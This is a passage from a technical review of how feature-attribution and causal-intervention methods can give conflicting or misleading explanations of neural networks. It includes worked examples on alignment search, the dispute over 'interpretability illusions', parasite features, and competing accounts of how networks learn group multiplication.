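Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, generalised this to eight methods, including these four. Each method fits a simple model to the network in some neighbourhood of the input, but the methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. If the network is more complex than the simple model, each explanation fits badly in at least one neighbourhood. Han and colleagues conclude that there is no point looking for the best explanation until somebody specifies the neighbourhood. Their account doesn't cover DeepLIFT or Grad-CAM, a popular way to make heatmaps of images.

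*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) covers more methods, 26 in total. Three choices determine each one: how it removes inputs, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises the effects. When leave-one-out and Shapley values both remove inputs by setting them to zero, they differ only in how they summarise the effects. Covert and colleagues also combined the choices to create more than 60 new methods, so the number of possible "explanations" of one output depends partly on how many combinations people define.

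A later approach makes the derivation especially simple. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) expands the network's function into separate effects and interactions between inputs. Around the baseline (1, 1), the product is

xy = 1 + (x − 1) + (y − 1) + (x − 1)(y − 1).

At (2, 3) the expansion is 1 + 1 + 2 + 2, where the terms come from the baseline, x alone, y alone, and x and y together, in that order. Integrated gradients and Shapley values split the shared 2 equally, which gives scores of (2, 3). Leave-one-out counts the full 2 for each input, which gives (3, 4). Anyone who has the expansion can calculate both sets of scores, so there is nothing left to test.

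Attributions can satisfy completeness without splitting credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

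More recent work extends these accounts. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies local approximation to scores for training examples and for a network's internal components. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the input space in which different methods agree.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that attribution methods satisfying completeness and a linearity condition, such as integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. The flat function above shows how this can happen, since its score is 1 even though raising x would have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the network many times to answer it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025)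 similarly concludes that people can't learn anything definite about the function from an explanation of one output unless they can assume that the function is simple or robust.

Both explanations must also be derived from the same function, and the data may not determine which function that is. Suppose two inputs are always equal, such as readings of the same temperature from two thermometers. A network that uses only the first input and a network that uses only the second agree on all the data, but ranking the inputs accurately by importance gives opposite orders for the two networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) generalises this with a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are collinear, meaning they move together. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that attributions also differ between different kinds of model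 whose predictions match.

### How people choose between conflicting scores

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-one (84%) said they had often found that explanation methods disagreed about the same prediction. Nearly all thought the methods' raw scores were not comparable, but they expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, in what order and in which direction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

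*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) calls this a large practitioner study, though it had only 25 interviews. Krishna and colleagues also measured disagreement directly, using six explanation methods. On a network that classified criminal defendants from seven facts about each, the plain gradient and gradient times input consistently disagreed, while gradient times input and integrated gradients consistently agreed. We would expect the first result from the investment example, since slopes and contributions are different quantities. On news articles, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words in the same position.

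They then showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When the explanations differed, participants chose *KernelSHAP*, which estimates Shapley values, 67% of the times it appeared, and gradient times input only 7%. The most common reason (33%) was that a method had better theory or a more recent paper behind it. Almost as often, people chose an explanation because it matched their intuition. Ancona and colleagues had warned against this because it favours what people expect over what the network does.

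Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method; five had no way to decide; and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model. The paper's figure of 86% for people who use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do therefore represents only 12 of the 14. Still, the problem seems to persist, as *XALIGN* (2026) says that users lack streamlined ways to understand why explanations differ.

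Sarpong and Commey propose that researchers first check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same inputs, then compare baselines and the treatment of missing inputs, and then measure the error in each calculation. Researchers should report a substantive disagreement only if the methods pass every step. This procedure is sensible but incomplete. For the product xy, leave-one-out and Shapley values from zero would pass every step, even though they differ only in how they summarise the inputs' effects. If two methods also summarise those effects in the same way, they calculate the same quantity, and any remaining difference must be an error.

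Another response is to change the network. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains networks so that explanation methods agree more. This could help someone building a new network, but it can't show which explanation was right about an existing one. The added agreement may also partly reflect a simpler network, since all the methods agree on a linear function.

### The same probabilities from different logits

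Even a correct derivation can mislead if it starts from a quantity that the network's behaviour leaves undetermined. A classifier usually calculates a raw score for each possible answer, known as a *logit*, and then turns the logits into probabilities with the *softmax* formula:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same for every input, but the slope of each logit changes by the slope of g. Srinivas and Fleuret pointed this out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020). Since g can be any function, the slopes can be almost anything.

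Suppose a network chooses between two answers, with logits 2x and y. At the input x = 1, y = 1, the first answer has a probability of 73%. Gradient times input, applied to the first logit, gives x a score of 2 and y a score of 0, so y seems to play no part. Adding 5y to both logits makes them 2x + 5y and 6y. The probability stays at 73%, but y's score rises to 5, so y now seems to matter most. Both sets of scores are correct for the first logit but misleading about the probability, which depends only on the difference between the logits. That difference is 2x − y in both networks, so increasing x raises the probability of the first answer and increasing y lowers it.

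*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, an image classifier. An altered version of the network produced the same output probabilities, but its heatmaps were badly distorted when the attribution method used logits. Heatmaps based on the probabilities did not change. For the same reason, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that pixel-deletion tests of an attribution track probabilities or accuracy instead of logits.

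Logit gradients in ordinary networks still often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because the logits also carry information about what typical images of each class look like. The gradients became more informative when they trained networks to carry more of this information, and got worse when they reduced it. These results support their explanation, which implies that a clear heatmap may partly describe the images rather than how the network tells them apart.

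Switching to probabilities doesn't make slopes reliable in general. In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas notes that two models can agree at infinitely many points and still have very different gradients. For instance, x and x + sin(2πx) are equal at every whole number, but their slopes there are 1 and about 7.3. If a network only ever receives whole numbers, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255, nobody can tell from its outputs which function it uses. Leave-one-out and Shapley values are the same for both functions if the baseline is also a whole number, because they use only observable outputs. Srinivas proposes training networks to be smooth, which rules out ripples like the sine term.

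### Rearranging the inside of a network

Changes to a network's internals can also leave the whole function intact. The simplest is to reorder the neurons in a layer and move their connections with them. Another is to rescale a ReLU neuron. Suppose the neuron calculates ReLU(x + 2y) and passes it on with a weight of 3. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing one by 10 gives

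0.3 × ReLU(10x + 20y) = 3 × ReLU(x + 2y).

The neuron's activation is now ten times as large, and nothing later in the network is any different.

An attention head's weights can be changed in many more ways without affecting its output. For any invertible matrix M, replacing the head's value matrix Wᵥ with MWᵥ and its output matrix Wₒ with WₒM⁻¹ leaves the product WₒWᵥ unchanged, because M⁻¹ and M cancel. In the quote network, reversing the signs of both matrices would make −1 rather than +1 stand for a double quote, and the network would close every string as before.

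| Change | What differs afterwards | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Add one function to every logit | Each logit and its slope | Probabilities and differences between logits |
| Reorder neurons | Each neuron's position | What each neuron responds to and affects |
| Rescale a ReLU neuron | The size of its activation and weights | When it is on, and its effect on the output |
| Re-encode an attention head's values | Each entry in the value vector | Where the head attends, and what it adds to the residual stream |

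The claim "the head copies the type of the opening quote" therefore still holds when the network is rearranged, while "a positive value means a double quote" holds only for one way of writing the network. If two researchers disagree about a claim like the second, they should first check whether one network is a rearrangement of the other.

Srinivas thinks the problem is more serious, because a complex invertible transformation could make a network's internal representation unintelligible without changing its behaviour. Some researchers reply that ReLU gives individual neurons a special status, which is partly right. Mixing two ReLU neurons usually changes the function, since ReLU(a + b) is not generally ReLU(a) + ReLU(b), so individual neurons are less arbitrary than the entries in a value vector. But that doesn't mean each neuron stands for something a person would recognise, and Srinivas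 considers it risky to rely on structure that nobody deliberately trained into the network.

Some experiments also give the same result after a rearrangement. Replacing a head's values with those from another prompt has the same effect on the output however the head encodes them, because the replacement uses the same encoding. Setting an activation to a fixed number such as 5 may have a different effect if the encoding changes. The same can happen with zero, because a network could add a constant to all of a head's values and subtract its effect later. Replacing the values with their average avoids this, since the average shifts by the same constant.

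Not every pair of networks with the same function is a rearrangement, though. Consider these two, where the inner ReLUs are neurons in the first layer:

- Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

A and B give the same output for every input. At (3, 1) the output is 1, and integrated gradients from zero gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, because it uses only the slopes of the overall function. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property *implementation invariance* and think every attribution method should have it. The standard version of DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for A but (2, −1) for B, so it is not implementation-invariant, although Sarpong and Commey list it as such.

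DeepLIFT's sensitivity to the wiring is a flaw for someone who wants to know how inputs affect outputs. But a researcher who wants to know the mechanism can't use an invariant method to choose between A and B, or between sorting and tallying if the two networks doing them gave identical outputs. A and B do differ internally. When x₁ is 0.5, the first neuron's value is 0.5 in A and 0 in B, and reordering or rescaling the neurons can't turn one network into the other.

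## Third check: intervene inside the network

Exclusive-or (XOR) takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Even a test on all four possible inputs can't distinguish these two algorithms:

- Algorithm A: (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- Algorithm B: (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

| Input (a, b) | A: a OR b | A: a AND b | B: a AND NOT b | B: b AND NOT a | Output of both |
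|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An interchange intervention distinguishes the two algorithms. We run each one on (1, 1), but replace its first intermediate value with the one it takes on (1, 0). In algorithm A that value, a OR b, is 1 on both inputs, so the output is still 0. In algorithm B the value, a AND NOT b, changes from 0 to 1, so the output becomes 1.

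The same experiment works on networks. Here is a two-neuron network for each algorithm, where an output above 0.5 counts as 1:

- For algorithm A: ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)
- For algorithm B: ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

On the input (1, 1), the first network's neurons have the values 2 and 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. If we replace the first neuron's value with 1, its value on (1, 0), the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1, which still counts as 0. In the second network, the same replacement changes the output from 0 to 1.

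A researcher could also have told these networks apart by reading their neurons' values on the input (1, 1). But a neuron can track a quantity that the rest of the network doesn't use, and only changing the neuron's value shows whether the output depends on it.

Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. The network runs on a *base* input, and a *source* input supplies the replacement value. The *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. XOR has 16 such pairs. When a researcher swaps the first neuron's value in the network for algorithm A, that algorithm predicts all 16 results. Algorithm B predicts 10 of them (62.5%) even though it is wrong about what the neuron does, so a middling score is weak evidence. An algorithm that scores 100% for all its intermediate values is causally aligned with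 the network at the corresponding neurons.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether such tests provide *identifiability*, meaning that exactly one explanation passes them. They trained networks on logic gates such as XOR. The basic network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, small enough for a computer to try every circuit.

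They searched in two ways. The circuit-first search tested each possible subset of neurons and connections by deleting everything else and checking whether the remainder still gave the right answers. It then looked for interpretations of each circuit that passed. An interpretation assigns each neuron a threshold, above which its activation counts as 1, so that the neuron acts as a logic gate on the neurons before it. The algorithm-first search started from a formula for XOR, assigned each of its intermediate values to a group of neurons, and tested the assignment with interchange interventions.

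In one XOR network, the circuit-first search found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. The circuits averaged 535.8 interpretations each, about 45,500 in total. The algorithm-first search tried only two algorithms on the same network and found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first count is too low, because the researchers skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

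Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected a reduction because a network with more to do should use its neurons more efficiently. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but each circuit then had about seven times as many interpretations.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was too big to search completely, so they searched only its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits that worked. Any of these can be joined to all the earlier layers to make a working circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

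Choosing the sparsest circuit doesn't solve the problem. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one of the twelve sparsest circuits. Sparsity could also favour the wrong explanation. If a network calculates a value twice and uses both copies, the sparsest circuit that works may contain only one of them.

### Which of them conflict

Méloux and colleagues define two explanations as incompatible if they differ at all in the algorithm or its location, so they regard most of these explanations as incompatible. But many of them can be true together.

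This is clearest for the circuits, because "these neurons are enough to compute XOR" can be true of 85 different subsets at once. If a circuit still works with one more neuron added, the search counts the larger set as a second circuit. The circuits are rivals only if each researcher claims that the network relies on one circuit alone. Ablating the circuit would test that claim, as it did for the quote network.

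Some of the algorithms are the same claim in different words. In the network with the 24 interpretations, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR, and four aligned perfectly. One is algorithm A, and another is NOT (both OR neither), which uses the same neurons. A neuron that stands for "a OR b" in algorithm A stands for "neither" in this formula, with 0 and 1 exchanged. The two formulas are logically equivalent.

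Algorithm A also aligned with that network in two places, because a OR b could be matched to either of two neurons. Both locations can be right, just as a program can contain two copies of a sorting step. It would be false to claim that only one of the neurons mattered, because swaps in either one changed the output.

Two of the 24 interpretations agree about the first layer, where one neuron calculates NOT (a AND b) and another calculates NOT (a OR b). They differ about a neuron in the next layer, which either combines the two values with OR or just copies the first. This makes no difference on real inputs, because OR and copying give different results only if the first value is 0 and the second is 1, which would require a and b to be both 1 and both 0 at once. An interchange intervention can create this combination by running the network on (0, 0), where both values are 1, and replacing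 the first with its value on (1, 1), which is 0. The neuron in the next layer should then be on if it calculates OR and off if it copies the first value.

These interpretations are therefore rivals, and a single experiment could decide between them. But that experiment would put the network into a state that no input produces, so someone who wants to know how the network handles real inputs might reasonably treat the two as one explanation.

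Algorithms A and B conflict more seriously if they make claims about the same neuron. Their predictions differ for 6 of the 16 swaps, so they can both score perfectly only in different neurons or groups of neurons. The raw counts therefore overstate the number of rival mechanisms, but they show that passing these tests doesn't prove an explanation is the only one.

### Maps that can fit anything

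So far, each intermediate value has had its own neuron or group of neurons. In larger networks, one value is often spread over many neurons, each of which also helps carry other values. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) deals with this by converting a layer's activations h into new coordinates, z = φ(h), where φ is an invertible function called an *alignment map*. The researcher swaps some of the coordinates in z and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. Training adjusts φ, but not the network, until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

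Researchers usually allow only rotations. A rotation can find a value that lies along a direction combining several neurons, such as the sum of two activations, but it can't calculate anything more complicated. Researchers usually justify this restriction with the *linear representation hypothesis*, which says that networks store information along such directions, but the definition of causal alignment doesn't require that.

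Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some restriction of this kind, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that does the task. The theorem covers swaps whose values come from real inputs, and it assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
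- in every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps
- the network does the task correctly

The second and third assumptions explain why the result holds. If every input leaves a distinct activation, a complicated enough map can identify the input from the activation and look up the values of the algorithm's variables. After a swap, the inverse map can supply an activation that makes the network produce the output the algorithm would give. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to turn the result into an output.

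The theorem does not guarantee that training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could. In their first task, a small network receives two pairs of vectors and answers yes if the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, the IIA of two candidate algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, as though the network no longer held their intermediate values. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

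A third algorithm, which copies the first vector and does everything else in one step, scored only about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm. So in practice, even a flexible map does not fit every algorithm.

They then used language models from the Pythia family on the task of naming the recipient when John gives something to Mary. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models had not learned the task even when fully trained. The largest began to learn it only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% from the start. A rotation's score rose roughly as the model's own performance improved.

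This last result makes rotations look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues also lean toward that view but say they cannot justify it formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so even rotations may learn part of the task. They will also miss values that a network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers had found such values in small recurrent networks but knew of no case in a pretrained large language model.

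Another restriction, used by Sun and Toneva, is to allow only linear maps that can't magnify an activation, which keeps a map from turning a tiny difference into a large one. Researchers could also report how IIA changes with the complexity of the map, or check how well the same map does on an untrained network. The check on an untrained network is easy to run and interpret. If a map scores as well on random weights as on trained ones, its score isn't evidence about what training produced.

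*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under every matching intervention even if no one knows where in the network each variable is. To locate the variables, a researcher also has to assign a separate group of components to each one.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Even a simple map can find a direction that controls the output but normally plays no part in producing it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x. It has three neurons:

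h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

The third neuron does the copying. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it *dormant*.

Suppose the network is running on x = 1 and a researcher swaps in values from x = 5. Swapping h₃ changes the output to 5, as it should. Swapping h₁ and h₂ together changes nothing, because h₁ has no effect and h₂ is 0 in both runs. Suppose the researcher instead swaps only along the diagonal between them, so that h₁ + h₂ takes its value from the source and h₁ − h₂ keeps its old one. The sum is now 5 and the difference is still 1, so h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as when the researcher swapped h₃. The swap has made h₂ nonzero using the difference between the inputs, which h₁ carried and h₂ did not.

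Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, again on the task with two names. They used DAS to look for a direction that carries the order of the names, once in the neurons of one MLP layer and once in the residual stream just after it. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on the output and repeated the swap with the rest. If a direction works only by switching on a dormant pathway, removing that part should weaken the swap's effect.

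| What the researchers swapped | Fall in the model's preference for the right name | How often it chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, ineffective part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, ineffective part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The preference is the difference between the two names' logits, so a fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. After the removal, the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, but the MLP direction lost most of its own. Swapping the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues called the MLP direction an "interpretability illusion". They expect such directions to be common, because at least three quarters of the dimensions of that layer's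 neuron activations have no effect on its output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They applied the removal test to h₃ in the copying network, which everyone accepts as the genuine pathway. The effective part of h₃ is the combination (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along it raised the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. They argued that, by this test, the genuine pathway would also count as an illusion.

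The calculation depends on using that combination at its reduced length, but Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction of length one. Rescaling the combination to length one removes the apparent illusion, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the illusion larger. The output is then exactly 5, and h₃ passes. The diagonal direction also passes, because the copying network has a single output and removing the ineffective part of either direction leaves the same direction. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't identify the genuine pathway in this network, though not for the reason they give. The test can distinguish between directions in the MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 768 outputs.

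Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in the copying network. Rotating the hidden layer's coordinates gives the diagonal direction the role of h₃, so the two accounts are equivalent descriptions of one network, like the rearrangements in the previous section. In GPT-2 Small, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP layer's neurons with the residual stream, which is a different component.

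Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2 Small. They say that a direction that changes the answer 4.2% of the time is a failure to find anything, and that a fall in preference can mislead. If a model gives a name a probability of 50.5% and a swap lowers it to 50.25%, the preference has halved but nothing important has changed. This is a fair warning about the measure, but the odds in GPT-2 Small were far from even. They averaged about 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7% fall in preference would bring them down to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with effects of this size could change the answer together.

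Their objection to a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had also trained directions to change a remembered fact, each on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only produce the source's answer, and nobody would expect it to work for other facts.

The two sides agree on most of the measurements. In their own experiments on the name task, Wu and colleagues found an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The two sides dispute whether the MLP direction is an illusion or a fact about how the network represents information. The claim that changing this direction changes the output doesn't depend on the answer. The whole-layer swap seems the most informative result for deciding whether the network normally uses the direction, because a layer that carried the order of the names should pass it on when a researcher replaces all of it. Two pathways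 that normally cancel each other would also explain the result. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but find it implausible that nearly every such MLP layer contains a cancelling pair.

### Interventions that leave the normal range

The same worry applies to many other interventions. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that swaps easily produce activations that no input would. Suppose a network's activations all lie within a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They prove that this can happen for every shape except a box lined up with the coordinate axes, and they find the same problem in practice with three common methods, including DAS.

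A result can still be correct when a swap pushes neurons outside their normal range. The first swap in this section gave the neurons of the network for algorithm A the values 1 and 1, a pair that no XOR input produces, and it still distinguished the two algorithms correctly. Grant and colleagues consider such a change harmless if it does not affect the part of the calculation that the explanation describes.

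In another example from Grant and colleagues, the change does matter. A small network sorts inputs into two classes, and an experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to two inputs from class B. The network then classifies both as class A, one through a neuron that class A inputs normally use and the other through a neuron that is silent for every real input. Both outputs match the experimenter's explanation, but the network used a different mechanism for the second. They also show that an altered activation can be harmless in one context and change the answer in another.

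They recommend that researchers repeat their interventions in different contexts and report how far these move activations from the normal range, as *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) has since done. They also trained alignment maps to keep the swapped activations close to natural ones with the same values for the algorithm's variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the distance without lowering the IIA.

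Staying close to the normal range may not be enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe false explanations that don't need a dormant pathway. They searched the language model Pythia-1B for a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They found an alignment map under which swapping the subject's gender changed the number of the verb. The map had connected two unrelated directions, one that separates masculine from feminine subjects and one that makes plural verbs more likely. The model can use both in its normal work, but not together in this way.

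The map was linear, only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Sutter and colleagues proved that such a map exists whenever the inputs separate clearly enough along one direction and another direction controls the output. A suitable rotation also exists under stricter conditions.

The gender rule is implausible, but a parasite feature can also resemble a plausible explanation. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Sutter and colleagues found two dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to hold this carried digit. Swapping in the value from a sum without a carry should change the answer from 91 to 81, and their best map often produced changes of this kind. But when they removed both dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of two-digit sums right, compared with 99.1% before the removal and 99.1% when they removed random pairs instead. If the model relied on those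 two dimensions for carrying, removing them should have caused many more mistakes. The researchers note that other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a missing one, so the result is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't rely on them.

They also moved activations within the two dimensions and mapped the resulting outputs. For the parasite features, one diagonal separated the inputs and the other controlled the output. For a genuine feature, the grammatical number of a verb's subject, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching outputs. This check is useful because it examines both where activations normally lie and how moving them changes the output.

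### Inputs outside the training range

Unusual inputs can distinguish between two explanations without any change to the network's internals. The two small XOR networks at the start of this section agree whenever a and b are 0 or 1. For the input (0.5, 0.5), the network for algorithm A outputs ReLU(1) − 2 × ReLU(0) = 1, while the network for algorithm B outputs 0. If two circuits from a larger network differed in this way, a researcher could give the same input to the full network and see which circuit's output matched the network's.

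The test is limited because the network may handle (0.5, 0.5) through neurons it doesn't use for ordinary inputs. A match would then support the circuit only for the unusual input. Méloux and colleagues tested their circuits on values near 0 and 1, so some of the 85 perfect circuits might well have failed on values further from these. They did vary the mix of training inputs, and networks trained on a more unbalanced mix had more perfect circuits.

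Sutter and colleagues tested alignment maps on unfamiliar inputs more directly. In the name task, they trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another. Its IIA was low, so the map had learned something about particular names rather than a general rule about their order. That is a serious failure, because the explanation is supposed to apply to any two names. The map did work on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set would have missed the problem.

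Grant and colleagues ran a similar test on artificial activations with ten classes, some close together and some far apart. They trained a small network and an alignment map on one group, then tested the map on the other. Maps trained to keep activations near their normal range did better than maps trained only to produce the right outputs. Across 30 runs, the distance a map moved activations from that range in training accounted for 73% of the variation in its accuracy on the unfamiliar group. The researchers knew the true variables because they had built the data, and the result may not carry over to language models.

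Testing on new inputs does not expose every false explanation. The map for the carried digit in Llama also worked on sums that Sutter and colleagues had kept out of the map's training. Removing the two dimensions, however, showed that the model could add without them.

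## Two disputes about how networks do arithmetic, and how they were resolved

In 2023 and 2024, two teams trained the same kind of network on the same task but described different algorithms. One team concluded that the network multiplies matrices, and the other that it counts overlaps between sets of permutations. A third team studied networks that add numbers around a clock face and described two algorithms, called the Clock and the Pizza. Later work has largely settled both disputes, though not through interventions inside the networks.

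### Multiplying matrices or counting cosets

A permutation rearranges a fixed number of things. Three cards, for example, have six possible shuffles, including the one that leaves every card in place. Doing one shuffle and then another always has the same effect as some single shuffle, and the network has to output that single shuffle. Mathematicians call a collection of moves a *group* if the moves combine in this way and every move can be undone by a move in the collection. The shuffles of three cards form the group S₃. Most of the experiments used S₅, the 120 permutations of five things, which gives 14,400 possible ordered pairs for the network to combine.

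Suppose the first shuffle, y, moves the card in place 1 to place 2, the card in 2 to 3 and the card in 3 to 1. The second shuffle, x, swaps the cards in places 1 and 2. The card that starts in place 1 goes to 2 and then back to 1. The card from 2 goes to 3 and stays there, and the card from 3 goes to 1 and then to 2, so the combined shuffle, written xy, swaps the cards in places 2 and 3.

The network looks up a list of numbers for x and another for y, adds them in a single layer of ReLU neurons, and gives every candidate answer a score.

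In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that it does so with matrices. If the corners of an equilateral triangle are labelled 1, 2 and 3, every shuffle moves the triangle onto itself. The shuffle y is a turn of 120 degrees, and x is a reflection. Each movement has a 2 × 2 matrix, such as ρ(x) or ρ(y), and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined movement, so ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). A set of matrices with this property is a *representation* of the group.

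In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them, and scores each candidate z by the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹). The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and z⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes z. If z is the right answer, z⁻¹ undoes xy, so the product is the matrix for doing nothing, which has a trace of 2. If z is wrong, the product is a reflection, with a trace of 0, or a turn of 120 degrees, with a trace of −1, so the right answer scores highest.

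Chughtai and colleagues found two representations in a network trained on S₅. The "standard" representation is the counterpart of the triangle and uses 4 × 4 matrices. The "sign" representation assigns each permutation a single number, +1 if it is made of an even number of swaps and −1 otherwise. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores.

They also looked for the product ρ(xy) among the neurons. In the neurons that used the standard representation, it made up only about 11% of the variance. But removing it raised the network's loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 that guessing evenly among the 120 answers would give. Removing the parts that depended on x alone or y alone made no difference.

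Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and noticed that nearly every neuron took only a few distinct values before the ReLU. The permutations that shared a value formed a *coset*, which is the set produced by following each shuffle in a subgroup (a smaller group inside the larger one) with the same extra shuffle. For example, the shuffles that leave the card in place 1 alone form a subgroup. If the extra shuffle moves that card to place 3, the coset is all the shuffles that take the card in place 1 to place 3.

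A neuron can use cosets to test whether xy takes the card in place 2 to place 1. This happens exactly when y puts that card in the place that x moves to place 1. If places 1, 2 and 3 have the values 0, 1 and −1, the neuron can compare the two places by subtracting y's value from x's. In the example, y puts the card in place 3 (value −1), while x moves the card in place 2 (value 1) to place 1. The difference is 2, so the neuron fires, and its output weights lower the score of every candidate that takes place 2 to place 1. If the places had matched, the difference would have been 0 and the neuron would not have fired.

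The ReLU also makes the neuron output zero when the difference is negative, so other neurons have to handle those cases. After the network combines all the neurons' outputs, the candidates that share the most cosets with xy score highest.

Stander and colleagues had good evidence for this description. They trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. More than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and for most of them the variation within cosets was under a millionth of the total. Removing the neurons that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. Apart from the sign representation, they found no evidence that the network stored matrices or multiplied them.

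### Why some of the evidence fitted both

The traces and the coset counts are closely related, as the example with three cards shows. The right answer in that example is to swap places 2 and 3.

| Candidate | Trace | Cards sent to the same place as by xy |
|---|---|---|
| Swap 2 and 3 (right) | 2 | 3 |
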